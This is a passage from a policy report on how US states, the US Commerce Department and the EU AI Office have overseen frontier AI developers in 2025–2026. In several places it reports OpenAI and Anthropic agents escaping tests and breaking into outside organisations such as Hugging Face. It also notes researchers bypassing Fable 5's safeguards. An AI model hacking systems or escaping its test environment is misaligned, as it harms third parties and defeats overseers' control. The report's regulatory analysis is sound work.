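The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business because the company began as a nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that they wrote to the company in September 2025, during the review, about deaths that families had linked to ChatGPT. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,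 left it to OpenAI to decide how to make the product safer but expected a response within days or weeks. OpenAI had announced safety updates, including parental controls, two days before the letter.

Delaware and California both allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead on 28 October 2025, subject to conditions. Delaware's conditions require directors of the for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The nonprofit appoints those directors, and its safety committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his state had secured safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

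The conditions let the attorneys general supervise how OpenAI governs itself, but mostly leave decisions about particular models to OpenAI's directors. The White House accord has the same weakness. The committee's power to halt a release also does little to prevent an accident like the one in July, which happened during a test and involved an unreleased model.

Neither California nor Delaware appears to have enforced the agreements after the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) does not mention the agreements, and the state brought its lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served its own subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring. Delaware could use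 the answers to find out what the safety committee knew about OpenAI's tests and whether the committee did anything.

The attorneys general had more influence over OpenAI before they approved its restructuring than afterwards. In September 2025 they could delay or block the restructuring, which the company badly wanted, but a year later they had to gather evidence and go to court. The aid donors Svensson studied similarly lost influence once they had committed their money. The two states could have kept more influence by approving the restructuring in stages or requiring a yearly outside audit of OpenAI's testing.

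### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 might have given California an earlier reason to examine OpenAI. In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that the company had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general had the power to pursue this possible violation, although OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework's ambiguous wording.

California does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. When the state's Department of Justice described its work on AI on 1 October, it mentioned the Grok investigation, letters to AI companies and two new laws on children's safety, but no case over the model. The department may have accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, or it may still be investigating in private.

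The November lawsuit contains a similar accusation, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, but this one concerns testing rather than a product release. If those policies are part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the state could try to add a claim under that law, but it would have to overcome the same problem of loose wording.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

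The federal government acted much faster against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released two versions of one model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and their report reached the government.

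On 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

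On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Few other US cases against a frontier developer have gone from an order to a correction tested outside the company, and this one did so in less than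 three weeks.

Whether the original problem justified the order is much less clear. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of Fable 5's outputs showed how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's tests support the correction but weaken the case for withdrawing the model.

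The government may have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, published in June, notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The government had not published the order or its reasons when that article appeared. A published finding would have let outsiders judge these explanations.

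Export controls were also poorly suited to addressing a weakness in a model's safeguards. The order restricted access by nationality, so it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American criminals. It prevented misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American and so shut everyone out. A company able to verify its users' nationality could have obeyed the same order while leaving the weakness exploitable by American citizens in the United States.

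The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm considers it new for the department to treat a model itself as a controlled item and remote access to one as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export.

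Within a week, members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control (letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, 18 June 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, which probably left the customer with little to gain from a ruling. The next company to receive such an order may therefore have no clearer idea of whether it is lawful.

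As it regained access to its market, Anthropic also agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. DW reports that Lutnick linked the end of the restrictions to commitments by Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security problems. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a transparent process and applied equally to all frontier developers.

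The order may have influenced at least one other developer, which had just seen a competitor lose its newest products for two weeks. On 26 June, the day Lutnick first relaxed the controls, this developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had received no public order, but Mayer Brown reports that it did this at the government's request and described it as a short-term step.

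## What has the EU's AI Office done with its enforcement powers?

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law with rules written for companies that train general-purpose AI models, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. By 6 December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but there was no sign yet of formal proceedings, an order or a fine.

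### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The talks began in 2025, a year before the Commission could compel anyone to answer. The Act also lets the Office open a more formal "structured dialogue" before it requests information, asks for access to a model or requests a change.

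| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Ask questions and suggest changes | The provider can decline |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The provider supplies the evidence |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to do so | Only if the information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |
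| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, less risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Some measures require an evaluation first |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | Make a provider's own promises binding | The provider must offer them |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission must show intent or negligence, and a court can overturn the fine |

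The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. A provider can answer honestly and still leave out a danger it has never looked for. An evaluation can reveal such a danger, but the Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to first consult the European AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

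Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers' access to a model may include its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and anything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. OpenAI and Anthropic give their outside assessors less access.

The Commission may have difficulty finding independent experts. When appointing one, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors may therefore count against them. The regulation gives OpenAI grounds to object to them but does not automatically exclude them.

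Article 93 is awkward to use against a developer that tests its models carelessly. One clause lets the European Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so these harsher measures can take less preparation.

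The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach. This power is the closest European equivalent to the order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, although the Commission would have to base its order on a suspected breach of the AI Act.

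The new regulation lets the Commission reopen a case that ended in binding commitments if the provider breaks them or gave misleading information, or if the measures prove ineffective. But it sets no date for checking whether the measures worked, so the Commission would have to schedule its own follow-up.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act, refusing a request, ignoring a measure and denying access to a model: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for failing to supply information or access, but Article 101 contains no such figure.

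The Commission must send a provider preliminary findings before fining it, and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. It is therefore unlikely to lose a case through delay, as NIH may have, but it also has no early deadline to meet.

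The Commission also avoids the jurisdictional problem that defeated Italy's fine against OpenAI. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore cannot escape by arguing that another country's regulator should have handled the case.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give this date. A law firm's article on Mondaq says 29 August, but this must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the requests went out that week. The later date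 may come from a LinkedIn post about the Commission's enforcement of the Act by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, the following weekend.

Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. There is very little public evidence on this beyond METR's count of the 17 recommendations it made to OpenAI. If several developers answered in detail, the Commission could compare how often each acts on outside advice.

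Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A developer's absence from the list therefore does not mean the Commission is satisfied with its safety practices.

The other requests concerned copyright. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content. Euractiv reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published one or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the same figure for the copyright and safety requests combined, so the number asked about summaries could be slightly lower.

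The Commission can send these requests just to check compliance, so none of them is a finding that a company broke the law. A company without a summary may believe that its product is not a general-purpose AI model. Unlike the researchers who studied New York's hiring law, the Commission can require an explanation.

Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to answer the requests sent in August, although the letters' title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that replying was optional. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request when it concerns certain AI systems built on top of models. Euractiv says the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that stayed silent. Article 101 does not require this second request, so it seems to be a courtesy or a precaution against losing in court.

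### The October questions and the planned proceedings

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first recipients of the Commission's information requests to be publicly named, in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* on 9 October. Both companies had disclosed that their models attacked other organisations during tests. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked for more detail and whether the attacks had affected any organisation based in the EU.

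KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and had the replies on 24 November. The question about risk assessments is the Office's first known attempt to learn what corrective action followed these attacks. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were fuller than the redacted documents that California says it received from OpenAI.

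On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission's position had not changed.

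Some earlier headlines overstated what the Commission had done. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced an investigation in October, but the article describes requests for information. Even if the Commission opened formal proceedings, it would still have to set out preliminary findings, consider each company's reply and then decide whether there had been a breach.

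### Does the Act cover models that are still being tested?

Before the Commission can fine anyone over the attacks, it may have to settle whether the AI Act applies to a model that a developer is still testing. Some legal experts argue that it does not, because the Act contains exemptions for research, including for research models that have not yet reached the market.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "as happened" with Hugging Face. On this view, a developer could run a dangerous experiment without breaking the Act, as long as the model did not escape.

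The weakness of this argument is that a company normally puts a product on the market by supplying it to someone. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face; its agents broke in. The effect on the EU market is also uncertain. Hugging Face is an American company, and the Commission was still asking in October whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources also suggest that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act supports this argument better. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, and Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and reduce risks from the models' development as well as their use. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release.

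The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not seem to have been a pre-release model. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to persuade a court that a provider's duties extend to its next product.

Anthropic could raise a different defence, that its testing partner, Irregular, had connected Anthropic's models to the internet by mistake. The Commission can fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, so it might have to show that Anthropic should have checked Irregular's set-up.

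The Hugging Face attack took place in July, about two weeks before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The duties had already applied for almost a year, but a company could argue that the new power does not cover earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid that dispute by focusing on what the developers did after 2 August, including whether they corrected their tests.

If a court rejected the Commission's view entirely, the AI Office could still act on released models but would have little power over accidents inside a developer, such as the most serious incidents of 2026. Such a ruling would leave Europe with a gap similar to the one in California's SB 53, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act to close it.

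### Too few people?

Published figures for the Office's staff differ because they count different groups. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The 36-person unit and the 38-person safety team are probably the same group, counted at slightly different dates.

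The Commission wants 38 more people for its new enforcement work. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* describes this expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific, so the posts were probably still a proposal at the end of July.

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030. The Office already has 145 people, but many of them do other work, so the two figures are not comparable.

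| Group | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unit that evaluates models, July 2026 | 36 |
| AI safety and compliance teams together, July 2026 | 72 |
| The same two teams if all 38 proposed posts went to them | 110 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation for 2030 | At least 160 |

Even on the most generous count, the Office would be 50 people short of Pour Demain's figure. Its workload has also grown, because it now supervises AI systems that companies build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Pour Demain's figure is a judgement about future needs, though, and a smaller team could do useful work if it concentrated on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, recommends this approach.

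The requests to more than 30 companies may be an early test of that advice. Officials can quickly check whether a training-data summary exists, but judging a frontier developer's account of how its agents escaped takes technical skill that is scarce. The Office will be using its capacity on the easier problem if the copyright replies take up the time of people who could be assessing the safety replies.

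A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. These would let it check a developer's fix without relying on the developer's machines. The Commission will need to isolate these environments well, given what happened during AISI's tests in July.

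### How long could a decision take?

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives a rough idea of its pace. The Commission enforces that law against the largest platforms in much the same way, starting with requests for information. Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Three cases that it had wholly or partly completed by the end of 2025 took very different lengths of time, going by the dates it announced:

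| Company | First request | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time from request to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (rewards in TikTok Lite) | 17 April 2024 | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| AliExpress | 6 November 2023 | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 | 19 months |
| X | 12 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, 5 December 2025 | Almost 26 months |

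The intervals are approximate. The first request to X concerned illegal content and disinformation, but the fine was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges. Part of the AliExpress case stayed open after the company made its commitments. Including only completed cases also makes enforcement look faster than it is, because the slowest cases had no outcome to include.

TikTok's case was resolved quickly, for reasons that may not apply to AI developers. The Commission threatened to suspend a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it. Anyone could check that the programme was gone, but if an AI developer promises to isolate its tests better, only its own staff can see whether it has.

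The October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic would lead to a decision in May 2028 at the pace of the AliExpress case, or in December 2028 at the pace of the X case. The models involved will be long out of date by then, so a decision would be useful mainly if it covered how the companies test all their models.

The AI Office could be slower than these cases suggest, since the DSA team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law. Politics may slow it further. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. But the fine was followed by a visible correction. According to etailment, Google changed its search results in September so that they no longer favoured its other services.

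### What dialogue leaves out of the record

Starting with dialogue has the advantages that Ayres and Braithwaite claim for persuasion. The Commission has also shown that it will escalate, at least at the lowest levels of enforcement, by sending formal requests to companies that had ignored its informal ones.

The Commission says its talks are meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. In describing the talks publicly, it has not named a provider, a fault or a change that anyone made. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice in 2025, and the Office held talks with providers for about a year before the July attacks. Outsiders cannot tell whether nobody raised the isolation of test environments, or whether officials raised it and the developers promised improvements that failed. The two cases would call for different responses.

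Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before going public. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The officials were better placed to know. If they are right, the companies did warn the Commission privately, but a leading member of parliament apparently didn't know.

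Secrecy also weakens the effect of corrections on other developers. OSHA's press releases improved safety at workplaces that inspectors never visited, but a company cannot learn from a correction it never hears about. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them. A group of researchers and civil-society organisations argued to the Commission before August that the system's credibility depends on penalties in suitable cases.

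The Commission has legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as protecting security and trade secrets. The new procedural regulation has lengthy provisions on confidential information but does not require the Commission to publish its decisions. The Commission could still publish how many concerns it raised in dialogue with developers each year and how many changes followed.

The Commission could start more easily with the training-data summaries. It knows which companies it wrote to in August, and each summary has to be public, so it could report how many of those companies had published one by a given date without revealing anything confidential. This would be the first public figure on how often a request from the AI Office leads to a correction, though it would not show whether the summaries were any good. Euractiv has found that many of the existing ones contain little detail.
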